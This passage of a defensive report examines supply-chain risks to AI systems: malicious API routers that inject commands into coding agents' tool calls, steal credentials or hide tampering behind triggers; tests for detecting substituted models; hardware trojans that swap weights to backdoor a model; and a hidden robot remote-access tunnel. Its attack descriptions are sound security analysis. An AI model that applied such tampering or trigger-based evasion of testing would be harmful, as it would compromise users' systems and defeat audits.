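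*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes the test method from the full paper. The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent running in an isolated environment. They gave the agent realistic programming tasks, executed every tool call that came back, and recorded network connections, changed files and new processes. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had turned a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or package. They also let the routers handle canary credentials, which are working keys that nobody else has a legitimate reason to use, and the key to an Ethereum wallet containing less than $50.

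| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a canary credential for Amazon's cloud | 0 | 17 |
| Took the money from the Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |

Fu and colleagues add the last two rows and report 18 routers that abused credentials. If the router that emptied the wallet was also one of the 17, the total would be 17.

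The two routers with triggers are the hardest to catch. One began tampering only after the first 50 requests. The other altered commands only when the agent was running them without asking for approval, and only in projects written in the programming languages Rust or Go. A buyer who sent either router ten sample requests would have found nothing wrong. The sample may have contained more such routers, since the researchers could detect only triggers that their own tasks set off.

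The sample does not represent the whole market. According to Crosley, most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates dominated the free ones, and the researchers did not cover enterprise services. A company that contracts with an established router provider therefore can't treat the study's overall rate of malicious routers, 9 in 428 (2.1%), as its own risk. The study also can't show whether paid routers are safer, because one malicious router among 28 paid ones is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

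An honest router can pass requests to a dishonest one. In Crosley's example, a developer buys access from a reseller, which uses an aggregator, which uses a large routing platform, which contacts the provider. Each company in the chain can read and change everything it passes on, but the developer chose only the reseller. To see how traffic ends up in such chains, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their OpenAI keys and set up poorly protected routers as decoys. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 output. The decoys handled 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running commands without approval, so whoever controlled the decoy could have run programs on the users' computers.

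Liu and colleagues also tried three defences that customers can install themselves. Crosley reports the results, all from artificial examples. A filter that blocked downloads from unapproved sites and installations of unapproved packages stopped every basic attack, but none of those designed to get around it, such as attacks that hosted the malicious program on an approved site. It also wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands. Software that flagged unusual tool calls caught 89% of altered commands but only half of the swapped packages, and raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless calls. The third defence, a log of all requests and replies, can't stop an attack but helps a company find out afterwards what the router handled.

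### Relays with ordinary storefronts

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied services closer to those a Western company might buy. They tested 20 relays (another name for routers) that sold access to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. To be included, most of the relays had to offer an English website, public prices and payment by card or PayPal.

The researchers screened 3,332 replies to requests for code and set-up instructions, and confirmed no cases of injected code. This is some evidence against crude, constant tampering. But the requests were separate questions with no agent acting on the answers, so they could not have activated a trigger like the one that worked only in unattended sessions.

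Other results suggest that some relays interfere with requests. In the first round of tests, four relays returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. None did in the second round. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the provider's own API. Either those relays had added hidden text to the request, or they had inflated the count. The researchers could check the account balance at one of these relays, which had charged for the extra tokens. The coding assistant's owner can easily make the same comparison, and a surplus of thousands of tokens would be a good reason to ask the router company to explain the difference.

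### How many requests a test would need

If a router alters a fraction p of replies at random, the chance that a tester receives at least one altered reply in n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one reply in 1,000 is altered, a 95% chance of encountering one requires

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995 requests

Wu and colleagues' 3,332 replies average about 167 per relay. With that many requests, the chance of encountering such tampering at a particular relay is about 15%.

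Sending 2,995 requests is enough only if the tester recognises an altered reply, which may differ by a single letter in a package name. The calculation also assumes that the router treats tests like any other request. If the operator recognises test accounts, repeated questions or well-known benchmark tasks and doesn't alter the replies to them, p is zero during the test and no number of requests will reveal the tampering. The company can make its tests harder to recognise by sending them from ordinary accounts, mixed with real work, but it can't confirm that this worked.

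### Model equality testing

Operators who substitute one model for another usually do it to save money, not to attack the customer. An operator can charge for a large model, serve a small one that costs less to run, and keep the difference. Asking the model for its name proves little, because the operator can instruct it to give any name.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that compares two samples of replies. The tester sends the same set of prompts several times to the API and to a source known to be genuine, such as a copy of the model on the tester's own computer. A language model picks its words partly at random, so even the genuine model's replies will vary. The test measures whether the API's replies differ from the genuine ones more than those differ from each other.

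Let s(y, y′) be the number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character. If a and a′ are two API replies, and b and b′ are two genuine ones, the statistic is

D = average s(a, a′) + average s(b, b′) − 2 × average s(a, b)

D estimates the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. If two replies from the same source match at 40 positions on average, and two replies from different sources match at 37, then D = 40 + 40 − 2 × 37 = 6. If both sources serve the same model in the same way, D should be close to zero.

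To check whether chance could explain a D of 6, the tester pools all the replies, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates D. After 1,000 shuffles, the tester counts how many gave a D of 6 or more. If only 12 did, chance alone would produce such a result about 1.2% of the time. A tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would conclude that the API does not serve the same distribution as the genuine model.

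A test's power is the share of altered models it detects. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the median power across various changes was 77.4%, according to the paper's abstract. The changes included fine-tuning, watermarking and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The statistic compares replies one position at a time, so it could miss models that differ only in how they combine characters.

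In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven had a different output distribution from Meta's published weights. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would flag about one or two of the 31 even if they all served those weights unchanged, so chance can't explain most of the 11. A company that had quantized the weights or added its own instructions to each prompt would also fail, so failing doesn't prove dishonesty.

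### Partial substitution and honest differences

Sending each prompt ten times creates a pattern that a dishonest operator could recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that avoids this by requesting only one reply per prompt from the API. The tester generates about 100 replies to the same prompt with a genuine copy of the model, then scores every reply, including the API's, by how highly the genuine model ranks each token in it. If the API serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of scores. Over many prompts, about a tenth of the API's replies should fall in the lowest tenth, a tenth in the next, and so on. An uneven spread suggests that the API is serving a different model.

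An operator might replace only one reply in ten, which would leave most of the sample genuine. Honest operators also use different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. A test strict enough to detect a few substitutes may also fail an honest operator who uses a higher temperature.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, separate the two by looking at individual replies. A change of settings shifts all the replies together, while a substitute model adds a few that look odd in any setting. Their test first measures how surprising each reply is to a genuine copy of the model. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.7 and one with a probability of 0.001 has 6.9. For a reply with tokens t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an assumed temperature T, the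 score is

z(T) = Σ [sₜ(T) − Hₜ(T)] ÷ √(Σ σₜ²(T))

where sₜ is the token's surprisal, Hₜ is the surprisal the genuine model would show on average at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. A typical reply from the genuine model scores close to zero.

The tester doesn't know the operator's temperature, so they pick the value of T that brings the sum of all the scores closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of honest settings. They then count the replies that still score above 3. To set a limit on that count, the tester runs the genuine model with 16 to 19 combinations of settings that an honest operator might use, and makes the limit high enough that the model passes at least 95% of simulated audits under each combination. In the main experiments the limit was between five and eight replies out of 200.

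The researchers tried this on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The false-alarm rate was never above 6.9% on 26 endpoints they considered honest. The table shows how often the test, using 200 requests, detected an operator who replaced 10% of replies.

| Model sold | Model substituted | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
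| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

Each audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one AI chip. The test can fail completely, with a 0% detection rate, when the substitute closely resembles the original. It also flagged one endpoint in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, although the endpoint's operator openly states that it adds its own instructions to prompts.

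With the same range of honest settings, both older tests failed to detect 10% substitution in short replies. The API-TAIL paper reports this comparison, which allowed model equality testing only two replies per prompt instead of ten. When part of the comparison was repeated with ten replies, the test still detected no substitution, even when the substitute model wrote a quarter of them.

*AgentProv* (2026) applies the statistic from model equality testing to an agent's choice of tools instead of its wording. The tester gives the agent situations in which several tools would work, and compares how often the API and the genuine model choose each one. Extra instructions from an honest operator change a model's wording more than its choice of tools. Such instructions caused false alarms in 7% of cases with this method, compared with 67% for model equality testing and 53% for the rank test.

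The rank test and API-TAIL need the model's weights, so the coding assistant's owner can use them only if the router sells open models. For a closed model, the owner can collect genuine replies from the provider's own API and compare them with the router's replies using model equality testing. None of these tests is suited to rare tampering. If an operator alters one reply in 1,000, a sample of 200 has an 18% chance of containing an altered reply, and one odd reply is well within API-TAIL's limit.

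### The audit of shadow APIs

Some services sell access to well-known models without disclosing how they obtain it, often in countries where the developer does not offer the model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these shadow APIs. They found 17 such services, used in 187 academic papers, by following addresses in published research code. The operators of 15 did not clearly identify themselves, and four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

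Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each of three services, 24 endpoints in all. They used LLMmap, a program that sends selected questions and matches the answers to those of known models. At 11 endpoints (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one advertised, and at another three they were unusually far from those of the official model. Model equality testing gave similar results, finding a difference in 40 of 66 comparisons. The researchers also tried both methods on endpoints whose models they knew. LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of the endpoints that served the advertised model. Model equality testing missed about 19% and wrongly flagged about 5%.

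The audit is good evidence that many endpoints did not behave as advertised, but weaker evidence of which models they served. In four of the 11 mismatches, LLMmap identified a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. It also matched the "GPT-5" sold by two services to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet both services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model with nine billion parameters is unlikely to come that close, and it is more likely that LLMmap detected a difference but named the wrong model. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that a substitute can keep up with the original on standard tests.

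An endpoint can also serve the right model but give worse answers. Gemini-2.5-flash passed LLMmap's check at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The researchers suspect that the services had switched off or shortened the model's reasoning to save money. A buyer should compare the quality of answers on its own tasks as well as test the model's identity.

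Evidence is mixed on whether more expensive services are more faithful to the official model. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy, but they tested only 24 endpoints at three services and could easily have missed one. Wu and colleagues found unexpected differences from the official model at seven of ten cheap relays and at two of ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had changed from passing to failing or the reverse, so a test at the time of purchase can go out of date within weeks.

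### Direct access and signed replies

The simplest remedy is to buy access directly from the model's provider, which removes the router and its ability to read or change anything. The company gives up having one bill and one key, and has to write its own code for switching to another provider during a failure. It still has to trust the provider to serve the right model. The company could instead run router software on its own servers, where the main risks would be compromised releases like LiteLLM's and ordinary security flaws. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM versions published before 9 August 2026 that let any logged-in user make the router send the company's provider keys to an address the user chose.

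Providers could also sign their replies. Liu and colleagues propose a signature that covers the model's name, the tool call and a random number chosen by the customer. The random number stops a router from reusing an old reply. The assistant would check the signature before running any command. They report that no major provider offered this when they wrote, so nobody has measured the overhead in practice.

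Signing has gaps even in principle. It doesn't stop a router from copying passwords, because the router still reads the request. A router could also change the request, for example by adding an instruction to install a certain package, and the provider would then sign a genuine reply to the altered request. For the customer to detect this, the signature would also have to cover a hash of the request the provider received. Xie and colleagues also point out that coding agents receive long replies in pieces and may act on an early piece before the signature on the complete reply arrives.

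A provider willing to cooperate further can share the random seed used to sample the model's tokens. The customer can then check a reply token by token against a trusted copy of the model, instead of comparing distributions. *DiFR* (2025) takes this approach.

### Routers that can prove what software they run

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is an isolated area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or change. The hardware can produce an attestation that includes a hash of the program in the enclave. Xie and colleagues used enclaves and attestation to build AEGIS, a router whose operator cannot read the requests. It works in five steps.

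1. The operator publishes the source code of the small program that will handle requests, and records its hash in a public log.
2. The customer reviews the code, builds the program from it and confirms that the hash is the same.
3. At the start of each session, the enclave sends an attestation that contains the program's hash, a random number from the customer and a fingerprint of the certificate for this connection.
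4. Software on the customer's computer checks all three, and sends the request only if they are correct.
5. The program in the enclave decrypts the request, forwards it unchanged to one of the providers whose addresses are built into the program, and returns the reply unchanged.

The rest of the router stays outside the enclave, where it checks keys, chooses accounts and counts tokens without access to the text. The part that handles readable text has 851 lines of code, few enough for a customer to review. In the researchers' tests, altered commands, swapped packages, triggered attacks and credential theft all worked against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. The enclave added about six milliseconds to each request, measured with a local stand-in for the provider, which is a small delay for a model that takes seconds to answer.

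AEGIS reduces the number of parties that the company has to trust, but the company must still trust the maker of the enclave, and attackers have sometimes exploited flaws in the underlying chips. It also depends on the certificate authorities that vouch for the provider's web address, and on its own review of the code. When the researchers planted ten faults in the code, one AI coding agent found all ten and another found eight, so a review could miss a fault that a dishonest operator had hidden well. The operator still learns the length and timing of each message, the number of tokens and the choice of provider. Because AEGIS must pass requests on unchanged, it also can't translate them between providers' formats, a convenience that attracts many customers to routers.

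| Remedy | What a dishonest router could still do | Whom the company must still trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Nothing, as there is no router | The provider | Separate accounts and keys for each provider |
| Signed replies | Copy secrets, block replies, and alter requests unless the signature covers them | The provider | Not yet measured |
| Attested router | See the length and timing of messages, and refuse service | The provider, the enclave's maker, certificate authorities and whoever reviews the code | About 6 milliseconds per request |

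None of these remedies detects a provider that substitutes its own model. For open models, Zhang and colleagues recommend that the provider run the model itself in an enclave and attest to the hash of its weights. The provider would have to agree to this, just as the router company would have to agree to use AEGIS. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* (2026) therefore argues that remedies must suit the interests of users, router companies and providers. It proposes adding protections in stages that each bring adopters an immediate benefit, and includes a prototype that works with LiteLLM.

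Until such routers are on sale, the coding assistant's owner could open direct accounts for requests that can lead to tool calls or contain private code. It could keep the router for work such as drafting public documentation, where an employee reads the answer before anyone uses it.

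## Checking AI chips and their firmware

The coding assistant's downloaded model runs on chips that the company rents and will never see. If such a chip replaced some of the model's weights while loading them, the file's hash would still match and a scan of the file would find nothing. Someone would have to examine the chip, which is harder than examining a file because the circuits are microscopic and inspecting them closely usually destroys them.

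### Who could alter a chip

Few companies make a whole chip themselves. The designer of an AI chip often buys ready-made circuit blocks (IP cores) from other firms, then sends the finished layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for many customers. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) and *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describe who could interfere up to that point. Several more companies handle the chip before a customer uses it.

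| Stage | Who could interfere | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer's staff; suppliers of IP cores or design software | Add a circuit before a clean version exists for comparison |
| Hand-off to the foundry | Anyone who intercepts the layout files or breaks into the foundry's storage | Replace a few logic cells |
| Manufacture | The foundry, or one employee with access to its files | Alter the layout or the transistors |
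| Board assembly | The assembly company and its parts suppliers | Add a component, or swap the memory that holds the firmware |
| Delivery | Distributors and shipping staff | Exchange the board or rewrite its firmware |
| Firmware updates | The manufacturer, or a thief with its signing key | Change how the chip starts, runs and reports its own state |
| Operation | The cloud provider's staff | Install old or altered firmware, if the chip accepts it |

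No update can remove a change to a chip's circuit. Altered firmware is easier to install but also easier to replace.

### A backdoor inside an AI accelerator

A hardware trojan is a deliberate hidden change to a circuit. Warnecke and colleagues put one into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and used it to attack a model that recognises traffic signs. They ran the design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, so they did not have to manufacture a chip.

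An attacker who alters a chip at the factory usually can't know which models it will run years later, so the researchers made their trojan programmable. The attack has four steps.

1. The attacker adds a small circuit to the part of the accelerator that fetches weights from memory.
2. Once the chip is in use, the attacker obtains a copy of the victim's model and calculates a backdoor that changes as few weights as possible.
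3. The attacker loads the changed weights into the trojan, with the memory addresses of the weights they should replace.
4. When the accelerator fetches weights from those addresses, the trojan substitutes its own before the calculation begins.

With 30 weights replaced, the model mistook a stop sign for a right-of-way sign in 78.15% of images that contained the trigger, a pattern covering 6.25% of the picture. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 94%, close to the original model's accuracy on that accelerator. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow it down. Replacing more weights raised the success rate to about 83% at most.

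The attacker has to reach the chip twice, once before or during manufacture and again after delivery. Warnecke and colleagues think states and multinational corporations could do this. However, in their experiment they loaded the changed weights by reconfiguring the FPGA, and an ordinary AI chip cannot be reconfigured. An attacker would need to build into the chip a hidden way to program the trojan, which the experiment did not include.

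A trojan can also do damage without a trigger in the input. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that swaps the input wires of some of the chip's adders. Every answer stays correct because A + B equals B + A, but the swap puts more strain on certain transistors. These age faster and eventually respond too slowly, so the chip starts to make mistakes. In simulations of four years' use, accuracy fell on average by 51% for image networks and 14% for transformers. The rewiring takes up almost no space, and the chip passes its factory tests because it still works properly when new.

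Neither study involved a chip sold with a trojan in it. The detection studies below used research chips, FPGAs and altered design files, so they aren't evidence of how common trojans are in commercial AI chips.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

The most direct check is to grind the chip down, photograph its layers with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a large trial of this method, published by Puschner and colleagues in 2023. They could not add trojans to finished chips, so one researcher secretly made 40 small changes to the design files of four research chips, and the others looked for places where the chips and files differed. They found 37 of the changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million logic cells.

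All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the images and found all 40 changes. They also showed that better images of this kind could still miss some changes, because some cells with opposite functions look the same. The 28-nanometre library contained five such pairs. In a simulated processor design, swapping two of these cells gave every program the highest level of access, including to passwords and encryption keys. Designers can prevent this by avoiding cells that have a lookalike, with little loss of space or speed.

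The testers needed a trusted layout, though not a trusted chip, and chip companies rarely share layouts with customers. Checking an AI chip this way would also be harder, because a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms at the trial's rate, and current AI chips have much smaller features than 28 nanometres.

Imaging also destroys the chip, so the buyer can never use the ones it has checked. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a dishonest foundry might alter only part of a batch. If it altered 5% of the chips and a laboratory destroyed five, the chance of catching at least one would be

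1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

### Power, timing and functional tests

Trojan circuits added to a chip draw current even while they wait for a trigger, so a tester may be able to detect them without opening the chip. In *PATCH-FFT*, Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026) trained a neural network on power measurements from an FPGA that was encrypting data. The network classified 89.56% of measurements correctly for dormant trojans and 92.31% for active ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. Accuracy for individual dormant trojans ranged from 77.3% to 100%.

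These figures probably overstate how well the method would work for a buyer. The researchers trained a separate network for each of the eight trojans and tested it on the same trojan in the same device, whereas a buyer would be looking for an unknown trojan in a different chip. It is also unclear whether the circuits in the clean class were free of trojans, because the paper labels that class "TrojanDisabled", a term it uses elsewhere for circuits with a dormant trojan. The tester needs trusted chips to train the network, but not for each later test.

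Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, look for unusual patterns in a chip's electromagnetic emissions, without needing a trusted chip for comparison. Their method clearly separated clean encryption circuits from circuits with any of four trojans, but only once the trojan was active. A tester who doesn't know the trigger may never activate the trojan.

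Timing tests look for signals that take longer than they should to cross the chip. According to Senevirathne and Rezaei, these tests require extensive measurements of how the circuit normally behaves. Timing a model's answers would not have exposed the trojan in the Xilinx accelerator, which added no delay.

Functional tests compare a chip's answers with those from a trusted source, such as software on an ordinary processor. Warnecke and colleagues suggest running the same model on the accelerator and in software and comparing many outputs. The coding assistant's owner could make a similar check by sending the same prompts to the same model on another manufacturer's chips. Small differences would be normal, because chips round numbers differently. But if the model wrote a secure program on one chip and repeatedly wrote an insecure one on the other, the difference would need an explanation.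 Like other tests, this comparison can miss a backdoor if the prompts don't include its trigger.

Many chips also test themselves, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes trojans that get past these built-in tests. The paper also warns that an attacker at the foundry could disable any circuit the designer adds to detect tampering.

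### Verified boot and hardware attestation

Firmware is easier to check than circuits because it consists of files that the manufacturer can sign. In verified boot, a small program fixed in the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware when the power comes on. That piece checks the next, and so on. If a signature is wrong, the device does not load the file. This stops someone who rewrites the firmware during delivery, but not someone who has stolen the signing key. An attacker may also be able to install an old version that has a valid signature and a known flaw, unless the chip rejects older versions.

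Verified boot protects the device, but a remote customer needs hardware attestation to check the firmware. The chip produces the same kind of signed report as the enclaves that can protect an API router. The report contains hashes of the chip's firmware, and the chip signs it with a private key that the manufacturer installed. The customer checks the manufacturer's certificate for the key and compares the hashes with those of approved firmware versions. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has offered attestation on its data-centre chips since the H100.

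An attestation can show that a genuine Nvidia chip is running firmware that Nvidia approved, but not that the firmware is harmless or that the circuit matches its design. Nvidia supplies the chip, the key and the list of approved firmware, so a customer who distrusts Nvidia learns little from the attestation.

| Method | Trusted reference it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | The original layout | Lookalike cells; altered chips outside the sample |
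| Power or electromagnetic measurements | Usually some clean chips | Trojans unlike those the method was developed on; dormant ones, in some methods |
| Timing measurements | A detailed record of normal delays | Changes that add almost no delay |
| Functional tests | Correct answers from software or another chip | Untried triggers; faults that appear with age |
| Verified boot | The manufacturer's public key | Malicious firmware with a valid signature; altered circuits |
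| Hardware attestation | The manufacturer's certificate and list of approved hashes | A dishonest manufacturer; altered circuits |

### China's allegation about the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain what the regulator called vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 AI chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with US export limits so it could be sold in China. According to Fortune (2025), the concern was that someone could track H20s and turn them off remotely.

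The regulator gave two reasons, which TRT World quotes. US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was "mature". Neither is evidence from an H20, because the proposal in Congress concerns future chips and Nvidia could have the technology without putting it in the H20. A Chinese government adviser who supported the summons still spoke of what would follow "if" the chips had such risks, according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025). Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* says a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

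Nvidia denied the accusation the same evening. On 5 August its security chief, David Reber, wrote in a company post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that Nvidia's chips contain none of the three. He argues that such functions would be dangerous but gives no test results, design files or outside review, so outsiders cannot check the denial. The accusation also came without technical evidence and remains unproven. The burden of supporting it lies with the regulator, which could have had a laboratory examine the chip's firmware and network traffic.

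A later statement makes location tracking in Nvidia chips more plausible but does not show that the H20 had it. In November 2026, US congressman Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could build location tracking into their chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

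### Location checks for exported chips

Foster cosponsors the Chip Security Act, the main US proposal for such tracking. Its supporters want to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*) would give the Commerce Department a year from the law's passage to require a "chip security mechanism" on certain exported chips, so that officials can check whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, such as periodic inspections of the data centre. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a smuggler who knows the inspection dates can move the chips beforehand.

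Another option is for the chip to prove its location by answering a signal. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures the time t that this takes. Nothing travels faster than light, at speed c, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

c × t ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives the answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, because ordinary network delays could also cause it. The method fails if a smuggler extracts the chip's signing key and leaves another device in Singapore to answer.

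In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster's account suggests that at least one member privately had fewer doubts.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. The bill includes the Chip Security Act, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). It was not yet law as of 9 December. It was due before the House Rules Committee that day, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

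### Is a location check a backdoor?

Under Thomas and Francillon's definition, a backdoor must be something the user does not expect, so a location check that the law requires and the manual describes is not a backdoor. The check reveals only the chip's approximate location and does not let anyone read the owner's data or control the chip. Some of the bill's options, such as inspections, would add nothing to the chip.

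The case for calling it a backdoor rests on consent and control. Zdziarski's test includes consent, and a Chinese or Singaporean customer who has no other source of advanced chips has hardly agreed freely. Reber similarly accepts optional software that the user controls but rejects permanent controls in the hardware. He argues that a secret way in for officials is also a way in for hackers, and cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

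That argument is much stronger against a remote off switch than against a signed reply to a timing signal. A hacker who took over the switch could shut down a hospital's or a bank's computers, while one who abused the location check would learn where some chips are. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* carries a report that the bill's May 2025 version left room for off switches later, so a foreign buyer has some reason to worry. A documented location check is better described as a control imposed on the buyer than as a backdoor, but it would become a backdoor if it secretly did more than documented.

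### What buyers and cloud customers can verify

A company that owns its servers can turn on verified boot, request attestations and install only firmware it has checked. An AI chip normally reaches the internet through the server that holds it, so the company can also log the chip's connections and block any it doesn't recognise. Isolating the network would block a tracking signal or shutdown command from outside, but it would not stop a trojan that responds to a date or to something in a prompt.

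The company that owns the coding assistant can do less because it rents its chips, and the cloud provider controls the boards, the network and the firmware updates. The company can ask which chip and firmware version it is using, choose a service that lets customers request attestations, and check each attestation report itself instead of accepting the provider's summary. It could then fill in the firmware entry in its AIBOM, which is currently "unknown". Running a sample of its coding tasks on a second manufacturer's chips would give it some protection against faults and crude tampering.

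Ordinary buyers and cloud customers have to take the circuit itself on trust. They can't get the layout of a modern AI chip, and few could afford to have a laboratory compare it with the actual chip. This is usually an acceptable risk for a coding assistant, since criminals have much cheaper ways to steal its credentials. A defence ministry has more reason to worry about an attacker with access to a foundry, and it has enough buying power to ask the manufacturer for layouts and sample chips.

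## Checking cameras, robots and other connected devices

Buyers can open a camera or a robot and record what it sends, although they can't check the circuits of an AI chip. Many AI systems depend on such devices. A recognition system gets its pictures from cameras, and a robot contains sensors, a computer and sometimes models. The coding assistant's owner probably has cameras and meeting-room screens in its office, perhaps on the same network as the computers that hold its router keys.

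### How a device can compromise an AI system

A tampered camera can change pictures before they reach a model. If its firmware erased people from the image, a recognition model with clean weights would work correctly and still detect no one. A device can also run a tampered model on its own processor, and testing another copy of the model would not reveal the tampering. Outsiders can control a device through a hidden service, and they can use an infected device to reach other computers on the buyer's network.

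Hidden remote access and the use of devices to relay criminals' traffic have both been documented in products on sale. The Unitree Go1 robot dog contained a hidden remote-access service, and criminals have routed their internet traffic through infected television boxes. Altered sensor data and tampered on-device models are known mainly from research. In the BadNets experiments, for example, a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign activated the model's backdoor. Altered camera firmware could add the same yellow square to the image.

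Some robots use a language model as a planner, which turns a command such as "clean the kitchen" into a series of actions. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which researchers fine-tuned a planner to carry out harmful actions after a certain command or sight. *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) describes a similar attack and a defence called PROTEA, which checks for unsafe plans before the robot acts. This kind of check doesn't require knowledge of the trigger, but it does require information about the robot's surroundings, because "move forward" is safe in an open space and dangerous near a cliff, as Huang and colleagues point out.

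### The hidden service in the Unitree Go1

The Chinese company Unitree makes robot dogs and humanoid robots. Its Go1 robot dog cost $2,500 to $8,500, and Unitree aimed the most expensive version at research institutions. In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that the Go1 came with a remote-access service called CloudSail, made by another Chinese company. According to CyberInsider, they found it by reverse-engineering the firmware and examining a robot, and all three versions had it.

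The service started whenever the robot was switched on. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that the service opened a connection, called a tunnel, once it detected internet access. Because the robot made the connection from inside the buyer's network, a firewall that blocked only incoming connections would not have stopped it. Anyone with the right key could control the robot, look through its cameras and try to reach other computers on that network. The researchers obtained a working key and found 1,919 exposed robots listed on the service, though this count doesn't show that anyone misused them.

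AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from a group of security researchers, notes that the documentation supplied with the Go1 did not mention the service and that users had no chance to accept or refuse it. The researchers had told Unitree of their suspicions in December 2023. Two days after they published their findings in 2025, Unitree cancelled the key without announcing it. The company later called the problem a security vulnerability and said hackers had illegally obtained the key.

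The service remained on the robots after the key was cancelled. AHA! warns that the tunnel would work again if Unitree issued a new key, and advises owners to disable the service themselves.

The tunnel fits Thomas and Francillon's definition of a backdoor fairly well, because someone installed it deliberately without telling users. Unitree may not have meant to spy on anyone, since manufacturers also use such services for customer support. Either way, buyers had reason to remove it, because anyone who stole the key would have had the same access as Unitree.

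### Later findings on Unitree robots

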